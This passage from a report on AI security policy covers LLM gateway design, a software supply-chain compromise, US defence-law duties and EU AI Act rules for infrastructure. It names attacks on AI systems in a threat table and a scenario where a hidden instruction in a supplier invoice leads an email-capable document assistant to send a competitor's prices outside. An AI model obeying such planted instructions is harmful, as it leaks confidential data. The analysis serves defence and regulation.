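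### One gateway or many direct connections

Suppose the agency has 40 applications that each use three models.

| | Direct connections | One gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Model keys | Up to 120, spread across 40 applications | 3, all in the gateway |
| Data exposed by one break-in | One application's requests | Every application's requests |
| Teams that must install an urgent fix | 40 | 1 |
| Result of one failure | One application stops | All 40 stop |

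Direct connections are safer in the second and fourth rows only if the applications are independent of each other. If all 40 had used LiteLLM as a library without pinning its version, one malicious release could have exposed all their keys in March. An agency that ran the official gateway image would have been safe. Forty teams are also likely to differ in how carefully they manage updates and keys, and the Australian interviews suggest that some would not tell the security team what they had built.

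The benefits agency would probably do best with a few gateways, separated by the sensitivity of the data they handle. The public chatbot would use one, and staff tools that read claimants' letters would use another, with different keys and a different cloud account. A break-in at the chatbot's gateway would then expose no letters. The agency should also update the gateways a few days apart, since a malicious release could otherwise compromise them all at once.

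### Failures that spread through shared models and clouds

Organisations with separate gateways can still depend on the same model, cloud or software library. Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk, in which one compromised component affects organisations that are otherwise independent. Two water companies with no pipe between them might use the same supplier's model, and a map of their physical connections would not show this shared dependency. In the hypothetical grid attack that Thapa and colleagues describe, the operator's unsafe switching action also puts stress on neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same false information. They recommend that operators map such dependencies and limit how far an AI system's actions can spread.

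The paper offers a framework but does not measure how often this happens. The March attack is a real example of spread through shared software, though not of damage to physical infrastructure. The compromise of Trivy led to the compromise of LiteLLM, then of Mercor, and possibly of confidential projects belonging to Mercor's AI customers. PyPI reports that the Trivy compromise also led to malicious releases of another package, telnyx.

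A simple calculation shows how much a backup model loses by sharing the main model's gateway. Suppose each model is unavailable 1% of the time, a gateway is unavailable 0.5% of the time, and these failures are independent. With two models behind one gateway, the chance that the agency can reach neither is:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01² ≈ 0.51%

| Arrangement | No model available | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
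| Two models behind one gateway | 0.51% | 45 |
| Three models behind one gateway | 0.50% | 44 |
| One model behind the gateway, one connected directly | 0.015% | 1.3 |

Connecting one of the two existing models directly saves more than 43 hours a year, while adding a third model behind the gateway saves about one. The agency should therefore give its urgent letter sorter a tested route that bypasses the gateway before it pays for another model.

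## Legal duties in US defence and in the European Union

The principles for control systems and the guidance on agents are voluntary, and the inventory that US civilian agencies must publish contains little about security. Two laws go further. The US defence authorisation act of December 2025 orders the Defense Department to write security rules for its own AI and for the contractors who supply it, and the EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI that keeps critical infrastructure safe. Both are in force, but so far inspectors can check little under either law.

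### Sections 1512 and 1513

Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put a department-wide AI security policy into effect. The policy must address seven threats. The examples in the table describe an invented assistant that searches military contracts.

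| Threat named in the law | Example |
|---|---|
| Model serialization attack | A downloaded model file contains code that runs when staff load it |
| Model tampering | An insider alters the model so that its summaries omit penalty clauses |
| Data leakage | An answer includes prices that the user has no right to see |
| Prompt injection | A supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions |
| Model extraction | An outsider copies the model's behaviour by sending it thousands of questions |
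| Jailbreak | A user coaxes the model into ignoring its restrictions |
| Supply chain attack | A new release of the model gateway steals access keys |

The policy must also set standards for governing, testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, cover their whole life cycle, draw on recognised industry frameworks and require staff training. Congress left the department to decide how often to test a system, what counts as passing and how long to keep logs.

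Section 1512 also ordered a review of the department's existing practices and a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must cover the risks of both authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from hostile countries, so the department has to look for shadow AI. The report must also assess whether commercial products for managing security, controlling access and protecting AI at runtime could defend the department's systems and limit the data they expose.

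U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) extends the duties to suppliers. The department must develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, then change its contract rules to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host that AI to follow it. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems and should protect them to a level similar to national security systems. The department must also weigh the benefits of these requirements against how much they would slow AI development.

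The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the law mentions it only in section 1513. The difference could matter because section 1513 sets no deadline for its framework. It required only a progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) points out.

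A third provision creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements, by June 2027 (WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025)).

### What the department has delivered

Both June dates and the August date have passed, and the department does not appear to have published the policy, the update or the review. *Binders won’t stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, notes that the June deadline for the section 1513 update had passed, but does not establish whether Congress received the update. The law requires reports only to congressional committees, so the department may have met its deadlines privately. Even then, contractors can't prepare for standards they haven't seen.

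The department's wish to adopt AI quickly could also weaken the eventual rules. Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, contrasts the act's binding requirements with Defense Secretary Hegseth's 30-day schedule for fielding new models. Congress set the duty to have a policy, so Hegseth's waiver board could not cancel it. But the board might be able to waive many of the policy's tests, because the department will have written them. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, is more hopeful about security than about other kinds of AI safety. He notes that Hegseth includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI.

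### The pause in contractor certification

Congress told the department to build the section 1513 framework, as far as feasible, onto its existing security programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether contractors protect the government information they hold. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI) and has 110 requirements from the standard NIST SP 800-171.

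Since November 2025, the programme's first phase has let contractors assess themselves. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase, which was due to begin on 10 November 2026. In that phase, the department could have required an independent assessor's approval before awarding a contract that involves CUI, as well as government assessments at Level 3, as Alston & Bird explain.

Contractors no longer have a deadline for proving their compliance to an outsider, but they still have a duty to protect the information. According to the Department of War, contractors at Level 2 must still assess themselves every three years and confirm their compliance annually, and the government will make some checks of its own.

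Self-assessments can be badly wrong. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in 2021. According to the US Justice Department, a consultant later put the true score at −142 (failures subtract points). The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. An independent assessment before the contract would probably have caught the error, though one case can't show how common such errors are.

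Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses (Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). More than half of over 1,100 responses to a consultation supported the pause (SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). This is unsurprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments.

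The responses also complicate her argument. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarises an investigation by Federal News Network, which found that respondents often complained about the cost of software, specialised systems and paperwork. Much of that cost comes from security requirements that contractors already had, so cancelling the outside assessment does not remove it. Hive Systems sells CMMC services, and The Cyber AB, which defends independent checks, has an even clearer interest because it accredits the assessors, but their point still seems right.

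Davies's complaint that CMMC concentrates on a single moment is a better argument, because the supplier of an AI system may replace the model soon after an assessor approves it. This is a reason to add continuous monitoring, not to drop the initial check.

The department's task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). One option is a narrower restart of the second phase, but the department has not approved it. In December 2026, a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon over the pause in CMMC audit requirements, arguing that it had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

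The pause leaves section 1513 without a settled programme on which to build its AI requirements. The department can still write AI requirements into contracts, but unless the independent assessments return, suppliers may end up assessing their own compliance with those too. CMMC also began with a provision in an earlier defence act, and it took years to finish.

### Turning a duty into a control

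An inspector can't test a duty such as "protect the system against data leakage" until someone specifies what the system must do. NIST, the US standards institute, is trying to provide those specifics through overlays, which adapt the security controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular kind of system. Federal agencies already use these controls. Section 1513 directs the department to draw on NIST's SP 800 publications where feasible, so the overlays are an obvious source for its framework.

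NIST plans five volumes under the number NISTIR 8605. The first explains the method, and the others cover predictive AI (8605A), generative AI such as LLMs (8605B), AI developers (8605C) and agents (8605D). An outline of 8605A (NIST, 2026) gives 11 sample controls and lists nearly 50 more that NIST may add.

One of the samples, AC-06 (least privilege), would apply mainly to people and their accounts in an ordinary office system. The outline extends it to AI agents, models and model-training software. It suggests giving the training, prediction and monitoring software separate identities, each with access only to particular datasets, model files and computers.

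Suppose the army uses a model to predict which trucks will break down. An inspector could check whether the system meets AC-06, as interpreted for AI, by attempting three actions that it should refuse.

| Identity | Access it needs | Inspector's test |
|---|---|---|
| Training software | Past sensor readings and repair records | Use its account to open personnel files |
| Prediction service | Current readings and the approved model | Use its account to change the training data |
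| Monitoring software | Predictions and later breakdowns | Use its account to replace the model |

The second test is the most valuable. If the prediction service can write to the training data, an attacker who takes over the service could poison the next version of the model. An inspector who checks only human accounts would miss this access.

The outline is not yet strict enough to serve as a rule. Organisations need only "consider" separate identities, so they could decide against them and still comply. The Defense Department would have to replace that word with "must". The outline's version of another control, RA-05, is more definite and calls for vulnerability scans when a system goes live, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets.

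NIST intended to publish full drafts of the first volume and 8605A by June 2026. On 20 October, its project page still had only the January outline. The page had a new title, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because a September executive order directed agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The series is due to be complete in 2027 if NIST has the resources.

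NIST also released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It describes results an organisation should achieve, and the overlays are meant to supply controls for achieving them. An organisation might use the profile to decide that protecting training data is a priority, then use AC-06 to decide which accounts may change that data.

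### A military document assistant under the US rules

Suppose a Defense Department purchasing office buys an assistant that searches contracts and invoices containing controlled unclassified information (CUI). A contractor buys a similar assistant for its staff, who work with the same documents. Both assistants can send email. A supplier then submits an invoice with a hidden instruction to email a competitor's prices to an outside address.

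| | The department's assistant | The contractor's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Main security rules now | The department's security authorisation | The 110 requirements in SP 800-171 |
| Who checks | Department officials | Mostly the contractor itself |
| Section 1512 policy | Applies | Does not directly apply |
| Planned section 1513 requirements | Would bind the supplier | Appear not to apply, because the department did not acquire the AI |

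The section 1512 policy has to address prompt injection, including the attack on the department's assistant. But no public standard specifies how many attacks officials should try or which failures they should accept. The NIST volume on LLMs, which might help them, does not yet exist even as an outline.

The contractor's assistant is less well protected. The contract uses the 2020 version of SP 800-171, which does not mention prompt injection, so the contractor could meet all 110 requirements and still have an assistant that follows malicious instructions in the invoice. The least-privilege requirement would help if the contractor applied it to the assistant as a separate identity, as NIST's outline recommends, but nothing requires the contractor to interpret it that way.

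The contract clause behind these requirements also obliges contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. But the contractor might never discover the theft, because an authorised assistant sent the prices by ordinary email. In May 2026, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed a programme for reporting and analysing AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. If enacted, the programme could help officials spot a repeated attack on the department's own assistants, but it probably wouldn't cover contractors' office tools.

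### When the EU's infrastructure rules apply

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

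A water utility might buy an AI controller that sets the speed of its pumps to keep the pressure in the pipes between 3 and 6 bar. If the pressure is too high, pipes may burst, and if it is too low, dirty groundwater can leak in. People could therefore be in danger if the controller failed.

The Act's introduction makes the answer less certain. It gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component, but also describes safety components as ones the infrastructure can function without. A supplier could argue that a controller is not a safety component because the pumps can't run without it. That result would be perverse, and the binding definition does not require it. Regulators should look at what happens when the controller fails.

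The AI would probably not be high-risk, however, if it only chose the cheapest hours for pumping and a conventional controller kept the pressure within safe limits, because a failure would then waste electricity without endangering anyone. Suppliers therefore have a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to put fixed limits outside the model.

### What the supplier must do before sale

Articles 9 to 15 set the main requirements. The table applies them to the pump controller.

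| Article | Requirement | For the pump controller |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Plan for burst pipes, contamination and false sensor readings |
| 10: data | Use relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible | Include droughts, leaks and holidays |
| 11: documentation | Record how the system works and meets the rules | Describe the design, tests and limits |
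| 12: records | Log events automatically | Record readings, pump commands and manual overrides |
| 13: information | Give operators clear instructions | State the tested accuracy and known weaknesses |
| 14: human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Provide a switch to manual control |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently and resist errors and attacks | Fall back to fixed rules if a sensor fails |

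Article 15 comes closest to section 1512. It requires protection, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection, although "inputs designed to cause mistakes" could cover it. It also sets no minimum accuracy, so the supplier has to choose an appropriate level and declare it.

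The AI Act also lets the supplier of an AI system for infrastructure carry out the required assessment itself, without an independent assessor. This part of the Act therefore has much the same weakness as the American system during the CMMC pause. European regulators can inspect the documents and impose fines afterwards, but the controller may already be running a town's pumps by then.

Suppliers of most high-risk systems must enter them in a largely public EU database, but infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. This keeps a list of the software behind Europe's water supplies away from attackers, but it will also prevent researchers and journalists, who found many of the errors in the American inventory, from checking that list.

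### The utility's duties and the overlap with NIS2

Once the controller is running, the utility must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and assign trained people with the authority to intervene. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the utility believes the controller presents a risk, it must stop using the controller and tell the supplier and the regulator. A utility that builds its own controller takes on the supplier's duties as well.

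Six months may be too short. A sensor that drifts slowly could damage pipes for a year before anyone notices, and the readings from the start of the problem might be gone.

Many water companies also have duties under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. It requires them to manage risks to their computer networks, including risks from suppliers, and to prepare backups and crisis plans. Unlike NIS2, the AI Act covers a model's training data, including whether it represents conditions such as drought. NIS2 protects the surrounding network, which an attacker is more likely to enter first. It generally excludes companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million. The AI Act has no such threshold, so a small waterworks may have duties for its AI controller but none under NIS2 for the network that connects it.

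The two laws have separate reporting rules. Suppose an attacker falsifies the pressure readings, the controller speeds up the pumps, and several mains burst. The utility and its supplier both learn of the incident at 09:00 on Monday.

| Deadline | Law | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 09:00 | NIS2 | The utility's early warning to the national cyber authorities |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | AI Act | The supplier's report, if the disruption to the infrastructure is serious and irreversible |
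| Thursday, 09:00 | NIS2 | The utility's fuller notification |
| 15 days after learning of the incident | AI Act | The supplier's report, if the incident instead caused, for example, serious damage to property |
| One month after the fuller notification | NIS2 | The utility's final report |

If the controller cut off a hospital's water for six hours and then recovered, without injuring anyone or damaging property, the supplier might have nothing to report under the AI Act because the disruption was not "irreversible". The utility would probably have to report the interruption under NIS2, but to cyber authorities, who may not be responsible for AI. Regulators could share every NIS2 report that involves an AI controller, since other utilities with the same controller would want the warning.

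### The postponement to December 2027

The infrastructure rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. NIS2 is unaffected.

The European Commission justified the delay mainly on the grounds that the technical standards were late. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy, and without a standard, the pump supplier would have to guess how many pressure errors a regulator would tolerate. The supplier might pay for months of tests and then have to repeat them. Some countries were also late in appointing the authorities to enforce the rules.

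Digital rights groups objected that the delay withheld protections the EU had already agreed. The delay also penalises suppliers that prepared on time, since their competitors can go on selling without the same costs. The standards may still not be ready by the new date.

The 16-month delay can leave some systems outside the rules for much longer, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin, until someone significantly changes their design. A pump controller that enters service in June 2027 could therefore stay exempt for as long as it runs, which in a waterworks may be decades. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, so the rules might eventually protect a publicly owned utility but not a private one.

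There is a strong case for delaying the accuracy and robustness requirements, because they need standards. The case is much weaker for delaying the duties to keep logs, train operators and report accidents, since a utility can do all three without knowing how accurate a pump controller must be. The EU could have kept the original date for these duties.

### Exchanging the two cases

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European defence ministry could therefore buy the document assistant without meeting any of the Act's requirements, and would be protected only by its own rules, which may be secret. The Act would apply if a civilian department used the same product, but searching invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Articles 9 to 15 would probably not protect the prices there either.

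An American water utility could install the pump controller without meeting any AI-specific federal requirement. Sections 1512 and 1513 concern only the Defense Department and its suppliers. A 2018 law requires water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their computers and automated systems and to review the assessment every five years, but it sets no standard for the AI.

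Purchasing may spread these rules beyond the organisations they legally bind. A supplier that wants to sell its controller in both the EU and the US will probably build one version with the logs and manual override that the EU requires, so American utilities would get them too. Crowell & Moring expect a similar effect from section 1513, because the Pentagon buys so much that its requirements could become standard for the whole industry. The framework would have to be published first, and contractors are still waiting for it.
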